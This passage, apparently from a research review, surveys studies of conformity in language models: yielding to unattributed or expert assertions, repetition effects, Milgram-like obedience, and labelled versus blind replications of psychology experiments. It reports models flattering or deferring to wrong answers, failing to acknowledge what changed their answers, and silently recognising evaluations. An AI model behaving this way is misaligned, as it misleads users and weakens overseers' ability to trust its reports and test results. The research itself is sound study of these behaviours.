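Some models also responded to cues that a sensible policy would ignore. When Bito and colleagues added a record of past meetings in which a large majority had backed one speaker's choice, four of the six models followed that speaker more. Three of the six were also more likely to follow a stranger whose shirt was the same colour as the popular speaker's. This is only weak evidence that the learned rules can be superficial, since one model did the opposite and two never conformed.

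The researchers then looked for a difference inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded its internal activity just before it voted and subtracted the activity under the secret ballot from that under the named one. They did the same for colleagues who had and had not seen the room. This gave two vectors, one for each kind of influence. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose steeply in the last five layers, where the model prepares its answer. Bito and colleagues suggest that normative and informational conformity work differently inside the model. But a sentence about ballots and a sentence about lighting would probably produce different activity in the early layers even if both kinds of conformity worked the same way. The comparison needs a control with sentences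 that have no effect on the vote.

### Whether the prompt simply tells the model to conform

In such a short prompt, a sentence saying that everyone will see the vote stands out. A model might take it as a hint that the writer wants agreement with the group, much as Orne's volunteers worked out what the experimenter hoped to find. If so, Bito and colleagues measured obedience to an implied instruction rather than concern about an audience. GPT-5.1's results fit this reading reasonably well, since a performance review is a much more obvious hint than a named ballot.

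Other experiments show that such cues do not always increase yielding. In some of Wang's runs, the partner, while disagreeing with the model, mentioned that promotions were coming and that the model was the front runner, or the client's finance chief mentioned a job opening. Comparison runs included an equally long remark about something neutral, such as a change of meeting time. The models yielded less when a reward was mentioned, and described the offer as a threat to their independence. They should have yielded more if mentioning a reward amounted to an instruction to agree.

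Shapira and colleagues directly tested whether the audience affects yielding by telling models either that the user would see their answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases, and a separate check confirmed that the models understood the difference. This seems to conflict with the fruit vote, but the researchers also told models in both cases that their score depended only on being correct. A model with a sensible policy might consider its audience on a matter of taste but would ignore it on a question of fact.

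These results rule out the crude objection that any social cue works as an order to conform. A subtler version remains, because an auditor who mentions independence after a job offer may also be giving the answer the scene calls for. A better test would keep the public vote but tell the model that the group admires people who stick to their own view. A model that cares about its audience should then conform less in public than in secret, while one that treats "public" as a cue to agree should still conform more in public.

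## The view that models respond to repeated text and not to people

The people in the prompt may hardly matter. Any prompt that reports a group's answer also shows the model that answer, usually several times, and this alone may make the model more likely to give it. On this view, much of what conformity experiments measure is not social. There is a hint of this in the base models that Yao and colleagues tested, where merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

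The obvious test is to keep the answers and take out the speakers.

### Taking out the speakers

Hu and Qu (2026) ran this test in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They gave six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from seven collections covering science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and logic puzzles. Each trial had four steps:

1. The model read the question and options. The researchers recorded the probability of each option letter and took the most probable letter as the model's answer.
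2. They picked out the wrong option with the highest probability.
3. After the model's answer, they inserted six lines asserting that wrong option.
4. They asked the question again and recorded the new probabilities.

Since they never sampled answers at random, any change between the two readings came from what they had added.

The source of the six lines varied. In the no-source condition, each line read "The answer is B", and the lines were labeled only as text that had appeared before the final answer. In the next condition, the lines came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on. The third condition used named peers who talked more naturally, such as Alice, who was "fairly sure" of her answer, and the last used a panel of expert professors. Two baselines asserted no answer. One was just a request for the model to double-check, and the other added six neutral lines, such as a reminder to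 review the question carefully.

Hu and Qu's main measure is the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that are wrong at the second reading. Unlike a conformity rate, it counts switches to any wrong option. In the earlier example, a model answered 80 questions correctly on its own. With peers present, it switched 24 of those answers to the peers' option and 4 to other wrong options. Its conformity rate is 30% (24/80), and its harmful revision rate is 35% (28/80).

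| What the researchers added | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions with no source | 66.5% |
| Six assertions from labelled people | 57.4% |
| Six assertions from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
| Six assertions from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models gave up two thirds of their correct answers after reading unattributed lines, although nobody in the prompt had disagreed with them. Attributing the lines to people lowered this rate, but attributing them to an expert panel clearly raised it, the only label to do so. The unattributed lines overturned more than half of the first answers with a probability above 99%, so low confidence does not explain the switches. When a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in any condition, the wrong answer had an average probability of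 0.92.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In Llama 3.1 8B, labelled people raised the rate from 68.6% to 77.8%, and experts raised it to 98.3%. In Qwen2.5 7B, labelled people lowered it from 91.8% to 60.9%. So speakers did matter in some models, though not always in the direction conformity research would suggest.

### What the controls rule out

Hu and Qu then varied the unattributed text to find out what made it effective.

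| Control | Harmful revision rate | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Each line worded differently | 65.9% | The model is copying an exact phrase |
| Answer options hidden (two models) | 75.4% | The effect depends on option letters |
| An option that does not exist, such as E when the choices end at D | 15.2% | Any text that looks like an answer will do |
| A wrong option chosen at random | 60.7% | The effect needs the model's most tempting mistake |
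| The answer placed in a retrieved reference | 80.4% | Only a human authority can raise the rate |
| The answer placed in a corrupted log | 67.7% | The model must imagine a person behind the text |

The result with hidden options is weaker than it looks because the models lost about 49% of their correct answers when the researchers simply asked again. The assertions added only 26.5 percentage points to that loss, and the expert panel added another 2.1.

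Another result suggests that some of the main effect comes from the added text disrupting the models' answers. In some trials, all six unattributed lines gave the correct answer. Models that had already chosen that answer still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time, and following the text cannot explain those switches. When the same correct answer was attributed to experts, they switched 15.7% of the time.

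The greatest difficulty for this view is that an unattributed assertion may still count as evidence. Someone presumably put it in the prompt for a reason, and a reader who finds "The answer is B" beside a question might reasonably take it for an answer key. Hu and Qu favour a similar reading, in which models treat the text as evidence and weigh it according to its source. In a further test on two models, unattributed assertions overturned 97.0% of correct answers. Describing the same assertions as an unrelated random string cut this to 52.0%, a drop that is hard to explain if models merely repeat what they have read.

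On this reading, the no-source result is a kind of informational conformity with no visible informant, and it is compatible with the view that models follow a context-dependent policy. But the policy would be a poor one, because a model has little reason to abandon a near-certain answer over six anonymous lines, and no reason to do so over a string described as random.

### Repetition against the number of speakers

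To separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of speakers, Hu and Qu varied how many lines asserted the wrong answer. In one version they repeated the same unattributed line, and in the other they gave each line a different named speaker. They tested two models on two of the question collections.

| Harmful revision rate with | One line | Two lines | Three lines | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
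| The same unattributed line each time | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A new named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

In Hu and Qu's test, a single unattributed line overturned more answers than any number of named speakers did. Repeating the line made it less effective, so asserting an answer mattered more there than repeating it. Hu and Qu suggest that one line works as a concise cue, while many identical lines start to look like interference.

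The results for named speakers are hard to reconcile with the deflationary view. Attaching a name to a single assertion nearly halved its effect, which should not happen if models ignore speakers. The effect of adding speakers also levelled off at about three, as it did in Asch's experiment. The resemblance is only partial, because a single opponent had almost no influence on Asch's subjects.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports a much clearer effect of repetition in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tests used invented people, places and events, so the models could not already know the answers. Each prompt contained tables that disagreed about one fact, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Models generally preferred a government source to a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side by repeating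 its table, adding a second user, or both. The next table shows how far the models' average preference shifted, in percentage points of probability.

| | Claim appears once | Claim appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One social media user | Starting point | 30.0 |
| Two social media users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Repeating one person's claim was enough to make every model prefer it, while adding a second person made little difference unless the claim also appeared a second time. This is good evidence that an apparent majority can owe most of its influence to repetition. However, the models had no prior answers to abandon, so the experiment measured how they choose between two unfamiliar claims rather than whether they yield. Repetition may also have helped here and not in Hu and Qu's test because here two claims competed, whereas Hu and Qu's inserted lines all supported one answer.

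People also rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A model that responds to repetition could therefore have learned to do so from human text.

Schuster and colleagues also showed that sensitivity to repetition can be largely separated from preferences between sources. They trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. Together, the training and the instruction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original source preference.

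### Larger and newer models

Hu and Qu's six models are small and answered without reasoning first, so their rates may not apply to the assistants most people use. Within the Qwen family, the no-source rate rose with size, from 62.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 91.8% at 7 billion, but it did not follow this trend across families. Results on repetition alone also vary. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that repetition raised Gemma 3 4B's ratings of how true a statement was, but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's.

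The most useful comparison for larger models comes from *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, in which Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Grok-3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each prompt stated the group's answer only once, however large the group was. One prompt reported that nine domain experts had all answered "no".

When the prompt mentioned no group, the models were wrong on 10% to 12% of yes-or-no questions about a short passage. They chose the wrong answer 16.0% of the time when nine other language models supported it and 36.5% of the time when nine experts did. Larger groups also had more influence, even though the prompt mentioned the answer only once whatever the group's size.

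In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. Each answer appeared only once, so repetition cannot explain which one the tested models sided with. On the reading questions, when the tested models changed their original answer, they sided with a human expert 91% of the time but with a friend only 40%.

In these larger models, the source mattered much more than the bare mention of an answer, almost the reverse of Hu and Qu's result. Model size may not explain the difference, because Bajaj and Tiganj gave the group's answer before the model had answered, whereas Hu and Qu gave it afterwards. An endorsement from "other LLMs" may also influence a model less than a line with no source. A fair comparison would require running the no-source condition on the larger models.

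Asking models why they changed their answers does not settle whether they were responding to repeated text or to people. Hu and Qu asked models for their reasons after showing them unattributed assertions. Of the explanations, 95% gave reasons drawn from the question itself, and 2.9% referred to people who were not in the prompt. Newer models also often fail to acknowledge what changed their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) removed a user's suggestion and asked again to identify cases where the suggestion had changed a model's answer. Nine of the eleven frontier models they tested acknowledged its influence in no more than 31% of those cases.

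### When a model continues its own pattern

Models may also respond to repetition in their own output. In a Milgram prompt, each shock the model gives lengthens the record of shocks, making it look more like a text in which another shock comes next. A model could therefore reach the last switch by continuing the pattern, with little influence from the experimenter. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) raised this possibility in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*.

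Models do continue their own patterns when no authority is involved, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named a word on each turn and asked for the running total. They then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have it, even when every previous answer was wrong.

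Refusals also tend to follow refusals. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked three open models series of similar questions. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous request, and 33% of the time after answering it. The pattern was weaker for sycophancy. When users suggested wrong answers, the models replied sycophantically 25% of the time after a sycophantic reply and 11% of the time after any other. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns.

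This does not prove that one reply caused the next. Neighbouring questions were deliberately similar, and a model that refuses one request for a weapon will probably refuse another anyway. The persistence faded when the researchers shuffled the topics, which fits both explanations. Sinha and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they changed the record and kept the task the same.

Pattern continuation and obedience predict different results when an experimenter changes the record or the orders.

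| Change to a Milgram prompt | If the model continues a pattern | If the model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Hide its earlier actions | It stops sooner | It goes about as far |
| Keep the earlier shocks but make further ones optional | It carries on | It stops sooner |
| Start the record with several refusals | It keeps refusing despite the prods | The prods win it over |
| Describe each earlier shock in different words | It stops sooner, if exact wording matters | It goes about as far |

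Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose the first test, which hides the model's earlier actions. On its own, the result would be ambiguous because the test also hides the gradual escalation. A model might refuse a severe shock because it could no longer see the milder ones that led up to it, and an obedient person might do the same. Making further shocks optional is a better test because it removes the orders but keeps the pattern of earlier shocks.

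Pihlakas and Dagohoy recorded every second shock as given without the model choosing to give it, and more runs then reached the end. This result is less informative than it seems, because the model also had only half as many shocks to decide on and so fewer chances to refuse.

### How much conformity this view explains

In Hu and Qu's experiment, models made harmful revisions 84% as often when the text had no source as when it was attributed to an expert panel. Subtracting the 10.3% of answers that models changed when asked to double-check lowers this share to 81%. A stricter calculation compares wrong assertions with correct ones in the same format, which removes the disruption caused by inserting any such text. The difference is 40.8 points with no source and 63.7 with experts, so the unattributed text accounts for about 64% of the experts' effect. For small models that answer immediately,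 this view can therefore explain roughly two thirds to four fifths of the apparent deference to experts, and all of the apparent conformity to labelled people.

The share seems to be much smaller in Bajaj and Tiganj's models. On the reading questions, nine other language models had only about a fifth of the effect that the experts had. Using them as a stand-in for a missing source gives a rough estimate from a different kind of prompt, but it is reason enough not to apply Hu and Qu's figure to every model.

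This view cannot explain several findings in which the answer appears equally often but its social setting changes. In Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, most models conformed more when the ballot was named rather than anonymous, and most followed a speaker more if peers had backed that speaker before. The auditors in Wang's study responded differently to a partner than to the client's finance chief. The view also does not easily explain why GPT-6 Sol adopted "anxiety" from its peers but never "excitement", however many of them repeated it. It explains little about Milgram's prods, because "please continue" gives a model no answer to copy.

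## Whether the effect survives when the experiment is not named

Researchers can test whether a model is reproducing the script of a famous study by comparing named conditions, in which the prompt identifies the psychology experiment, with blind conditions, in which it does not. A model reproducing a script may yield only when something in the prompt identifies the study. Naming the experiment would make no difference if repeated text alone changed the model's answers, and it should make none if the model has a disposition to follow the group. Such a disposition should appear even in an unannounced test with unfamiliar content.

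Leaving the experiment unnamed is meant to guard against contamination, in which a model reproduces published results it saw in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this problem about a study in which pairs of models picked words, earned a reward when the words matched, and settled on shared conventions. The models might have recognised a well-known coordination game and reproduced its published outcome, which would look the same as a convention emerging spontaneously. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers said that leakage may spoil some experiments, but that their groups of models also developed collective biases and tipping points, which they attribute to the interaction itself. That reply does not cover experiments with one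 model and scripted peers, because no group of models interacts in them.

### The design of PsyAgentBench

Bose built a benchmark, PsyAgentBench, that makes the comparison systematically. It varies three parts of the prompt:

- The label either names the experiment, for example by telling the model that it is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presents the same task as a routine exercise.
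- The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as strings of glyphs in place of lines.
- The persona is agreeable (warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony), disagreeable (sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others) or absent.

Each experiment has 12 versions, and Bose ran each version with 20 random seeds on 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments. Two experiments failed. In the one about returning favours, the persona determined almost every answer, and population collapse spoiled the one on false consensus.

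### Conformity with and without the label

In the Asch experiment, five scripted participants wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answered. The table gives the percentage of these trials in which each model adopted the group's answer.

| Model | Content | Blind | Named | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Glyphs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
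| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Glyphs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Glyphs | 0.0 | 39.2 | 85.8 |

In the blind runs, five unanimous wrong answers had almost no effect on any model. That counts against the view that repetition alone is enough to make a model yield, at least on questions this easy.

Naming the experiment greatly changed the behavior of gpt-oss-120B but had no effect on the two Llama models. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes gave the correct answer first and then wrote that it was following the group anyway, so it had probably not misjudged the lines. This pattern fits the script version of the participant view, but it also fits a simpler account in which the model treats the label as a request. An obliging Assistant could behave this way too, but it would be obliging the experimenter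 rather than the group, as Orne's volunteers did when they worked through sheets of additions.

The evidence for recall in Llama 3.3 70B, and against it in gpt-oss-120B, comes from runs with the agreeable persona. With that persona, gpt-oss-120B's conformity effect kept 89% of its size on glyphs. But the persona's sentence about valuing group harmony is close to an instruction to conform, and without the persona the effect kept only 47% of its size. So familiar content seems to have contributed to gpt-oss-120B's conformity as well.

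### Anchoring, framing and sunk costs

Bose ran the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. In an anchoring experiment, people see an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity, and their estimates drift towards it. The anchoring score is 0 if the number has no effect and about 1 if people repeat it. The framing score is the difference in safe choices between the "lives saved" and "deaths" descriptions. The sunk cost score is how much more often the model continues a failing project when the prompt mentions money already spent on it. The next table shows the results without a persona and includes conformity on the same scale.

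| Experiment | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anchoring depended on whether the model already had an answer and hardly at all on the label. gpt-oss-120B gave its existing answer when asked about general knowledge, but more or less repeated the anchor when asked about an invented quantity. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may not be a bias, since no other information was available. The policy view explains the result best, because a sensible rule would use outside information only when the model has none of its own. People, by contrast, rely partly on an anchor even when they know something about the subject. Bose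 did not test questions on which the model had partial information, where a similar compromise might appear.

The framing results were more like the conformity results. In blind runs, the model chose the safe option nearly every time under both descriptions. In named runs on the textbook problem, it chose the safe option 99.4% of the time when the prompt described lives saved and 37.5% of the time when it described deaths. The disagreeable persona reversed the effect, to −0.32 on the textbook problem and −0.46 on the invented one. A standing bias should not reverse so easily, but a model that has learned the expected result and whose prompt describes it as comfortable disagreeing might well produce the opposite. However, this persona also changed how the model treated risk. In blind runs with the persona, the model chose the safe option only about half the time under both descriptions.

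Sunk costs had no effect in nine of the 12 versions and almost none in the other three. But Bose stated in the prompts that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the sensible answer easy to find.

The model showed neither the sunk cost effect nor textbook anchoring, although both are famous and the prompt named them. These results count against the recall and script versions, and they rule out the idea that gpt-oss-120B performs whatever effect the label mentions. One possible reason for the difference is that "conformity" describes something to do, while "anchoring bias" names a mistake that a model might try to avoid. That would not explain the framing result, though, so the label probably affects the model in more than one way.

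### Refusals in the minimal-group experiment

Minimal-group experiments divide people on trivial grounds, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and then ask them to share out points. People tend to favour their own group. In Bose's invented version, a coin flip assigned the model to a group with a nonsense name. The model often declined to allocate the points (percentages below).

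| Groups | Label | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | Blind | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Named | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Invented | Blind | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Invented | Named | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Bose's software at first counted these refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model used a curly one.

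Refusals matter because the favouritism score covers only the runs in which the model shared out the points. In named runs with the painting groups, the score was 0.22 to 0.25 with no persona or the agreeable persona, compared with about 0.35 in people. Suppose the score is 0.22 and the model refused 24% of the time. If it would have split the points evenly in the runs it refused, the score across all runs would be 0.76 × 0.22, or about 0.17. If it would have given everything to its own group, the score would be about 0.41. The human figure lies between the two, so the experiment cannot show whether the model is less biased than people or merely refuses more.

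The refusals seem to come from post-training, which teaches models not to treat people differently by group. Either persona nearly eliminated them, which fits the persona view if the default Assistant is more cautious than the characters that replaced it. But Bose did not test a neutral persona, such as a name alone, so any assigned identity might have had the same effect.

### One model is not a population

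Asch's figure of 36.8% summarises 123 people, while Bose's figure of 83.3% summarises 120 answers from one model, gpt-oss-120B. Those answers differ mainly because the model chooses words partly at random and because the items differ. More runs would give a more precise rate for gpt-oss-120B but no information about Claude or Gemini. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested, which here is three for conformity and one for everything else.

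The confidence intervals also assume that the answers are independent, which Bose acknowledges they are not. Suppose the 120 answers came from six line problems, each repeated 20 times, and that answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size would be 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 11. With a sample that small, a gap between 0% and 83% would still be statistically significant, but a gap of ten points would not.

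PsyAgentBench has other limits. A single independent researcher ran it, using one randomness setting and one fixed scenario for each kind of content. The glyph problems were also harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10% of them wrong when no peers were present. The personas' wording overlaps with the behaviour being tested, so their effects may come from the models following instructions.

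### Why models conform more on harder questions

Models also often conform in other experiments that do not name Asch. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models, describing each as a knowledgeable assistant and telling it what four other AI assistants had answered, without mentioning any study. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, is a smaller relative of Bose's main model. It adopted the group's wrong answer on 5.1% of general-knowledge questions it had answered correctly alone, 21.7% of hard science questions and 57.6% of factual-recall questions. Across all the models, conformity on factual recall averaged 59.8% when the answer was a person and 77.5% when it was a number.

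The difference in difficulty probably explains most of the conflict with Bose. A model comparing line lengths printed as numbers has almost no uncertainty about the answer. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the correct answer's lead is too large for five wrong answers to overcome. A blind rate of zero on such a task therefore shows only that the model does not yield on obvious questions, and it may still yield on harder ones.

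That is still an important difference from people. Asch's result became famous because people went along with answers they could see were wrong, and the blind runs do not reproduce this. The effect that remains on harder questions is closer to informational conformity.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* also found that models conformed less on tasks they could solve more reliably. Its prompt mentioned a study but not conformity, and its nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test. On average, the 12 open models adopted the wrong answer of seven peers on 13.3% of the questions they had answered correctly alone.

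### Recognising a test without a label

A prompt is blind only if the model cannot work out what the experiment is. Early evidence that models can work this out came from personality questionnaires. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a standard 100-item questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a new conversation. A batch of 20 items is clearly a personality test, while a single item is hard to identify as one. When the batch grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average person to someone at the 88th percentile. GPT-4 came across as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic.

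The shift seems to occur when models recognise that they are taking a personality survey. After five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify one more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five items. Paraphrasing the items did not reduce the shift, so the models were not relying on memorised wording. Reversing the items, so that agreement indicated the opposite trait, roughly halved the shift, which suggests that a general tendency to agree explains some but not all of it. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, guessed that models had seen this behaviour in their training data and that training on human feedback had reinforced it.

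These models date from 2023 and early 2024. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, ran a similar comparison on four somewhat newer models, which answered health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers looked healthier when the model saw all the items at once. GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. O'Malley warns that a longer prompt may also change answers for other reasons, such as by encouraging a more clinical tone. Salecha and colleagues' test with a single labelled item avoids that problem because the label adds only one sentence to the prompt.

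Disguising a survey's purpose works with people but may not work with models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) used short descriptions of people that varied several attributes at once, so that respondents would not notice which one mattered. German respondents were less willing to accept Muslims and people from mostly Muslim countries as neighbours, friends or relatives. Some of the 11 models showed the opposite preference, rating people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine. The tendency to favour marginalised groups was strongest in instruction-tuned models, although negative biases persisted on less explicit tests. This suggests that the tendency comes from post-training, and it may not depend on recognising a test. A model trained to be careful whenever a prompt mentions religion or race would answer the same way in a survey and in ordinary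 use.

Conformity experiments are particularly easy for language models to recognise. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour by asking six frontier models to infer each study's purpose from its instructions. The models were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot. For studies of conformity and peer influence, they were right about 84% of the time.

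The same audit reran a study of herd behaviour. The original prompt stated how many others had chosen each answer, but in the new version the model had to gather their opinions from a discussion. The odds that a model switched its answer were about 1.5 times as high with the original prompt. Recognition of the experiment may explain some of that gap, but a discussion also makes the majority harder to count, so a model that simply responds to majorities would also switch less often.

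Research on evaluation awareness examines more broadly whether a model recognises that it is probably in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its values and often their precise purpose. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did best. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice than to a measure of what they notice unprompted.

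A model may recognise an evaluation without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six open models had a direction in its internal activity that separated evaluation prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies did. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. In the OLMo 3 models, the distinction already existed in the base model, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it.

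A model that recognises an experiment does not necessarily act on that recognition. Liu and colleagues found that models could identify a trust game and still reproduce it badly. Bose's blind runs may be another example, because a group giving unanimous wrong answers about the length of a line is one of the best-known setups in psychology. If gpt-oss-120B recognised it without a label, that was not enough to make the model conform.

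### The wrong-label test

The phrase "Asch conformity experiment" identifies the study and also contains the word "conformity", and either could explain the label's effect on a model. Bose proposes giving the model a wrong label, such as calling the line task a study of anchoring, because the two explanations predict different results. Bose has not yet run the test.

| Prompt | If the model follows the label's wording | If the model acts out the experiment it recognises |
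|---|---|---|
| Lines, labelled as Asch's conformity experiment | It conforms | It conforms |
| Lines, labelled as a study of anchoring | It answers correctly | It still conforms |
| Lines, with no label | It answers correctly | It conforms |
| Glyphs, labelled as an invented "agreement study" | It conforms | It answers correctly, unless it notices the resemblance to Asch |

Bose's blind runs give the third result, which favours the label's wording as the explanation, provided that gpt-oss-120B recognised the experiment. Asking the model after each blind run which study the task resembled would show whether it recognised the experiment. The invented study, which Bose did not propose, would add a case where the model cannot have read any published result.

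A label might also work as permission, because it reveals that the task is an exercise and may imply that nothing depends on a correct answer. Even the anchoring label could then make the model conform. The refusals hint at this, since the model refused less often to divide points between invented groups when the prompt named the study. A prompt that mentioned only "a psychology experiment" would test the idea.

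*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues, using simulated shoppers and 40 products, that blinding can also distort an experiment. If a model doesn't know that a researcher chose an unusually high price arbitrarily, it may assume that the product is better or that prices have risen generally. In a blind conformity run, a model may likewise invent a reason why five participants got an easy question wrong, such as a mislabelled option. Moderately difficult questions would make such mistakes less strange. They would also raise the conformity rate in blind runs above zero, so researchers could see whether labelling the experiment creates conformity or adds to an existing tendency.

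## Whether the model's own judgement changes when it yields

When a model changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney after six peers have said Sydney, it may have changed its estimate of which answer is right, or it may still favour Canberra but write "Sydney". Social psychologists call the first private acceptance and the second public compliance, and Asch found both in his interviews.

A language model's own judgement has no obvious definition, but a workable one is the answer the model would give if agreeing had no advantage, and that it would rely on in later reasoning.

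The five explanations differ on whether that answer changes. A model playing a research participant should keep its own judgement, as an actor does. The persona view allows either outcome, because an insecure Assistant might come to doubt its answer while an obliging one might just stop defending it. Training that rewards deference acts only on what the model writes, so it could leave the model's knowledge unchanged. A model with a context-dependent policy could revise its estimate when others know more and comply only publicly when others are watching. If repeated text is responsible, the repetition directly makes "Sydney" more likely, and should do so regardless of who will read the reply.

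### Four ways to look for a hidden answer

The simplest method is to ask the model again and tell it that the group will not see its reply. If the model goes back to answering Canberra, it was only complying. If it still answers Sydney, the result is harder to interpret, because the group's answers are still in the prompt and the model may not treat the second question as private.

Researchers can also read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. If the probability of Canberra falls from 95% to 45% and that of Sydney rises to 50%, the model's answer changes, but the probabilities show that the model is almost evenly split between the two. However, these probabilities describe what the model is about to write, so researchers cannot tell from them whether its estimate has changed or it merely tends to agree with the user.

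A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, train the probe to tell the two apart, and then apply it to new statements. A probe can detect information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. But it may have learned to detect something that correlates with truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds, and the model may not use what the probe detects.

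To check whether an internal signal affects the answer, researchers have to alter the signal. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run without peers into a run with peers. If the model goes back to answering "Canberra", those activations helped to cause the switch. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence, since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network.

### Social cues in competition with stored knowledge

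In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) argue that sycophancy and conformity are a single process in which a social signal overrides what the model knows. They put 15 models under pressure from one authoritative user and from three agreeing agents. Models that yielded more to the user tended to yield more to the group, but the relationship explained only 31% of the variation between models (p = 0.03). Models differ in how firmly they hold their answers, which could produce a correlation of that size without a shared social mechanism.

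For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they defined two quantities:

*S* = *L*(wrong, with pressure) − *L*(wrong, without pressure)

*I* = *L*(right, without pressure) − *L*(wrong, without pressure)

Here *L* is the raw score the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities, and *S* is the strength of the social signal. *I* is the strength of the model's prior knowledge, the same quantity as the lead Yao and colleagues measured. Zhang and Chen propose that the model yields when *S* is greater than *I*. When they plotted the two quantities, a straight line separated cases where the model yielded from cases where it resisted with 73% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, 86% in Qwen2.5 7B and 90% in InternLM3 8B.

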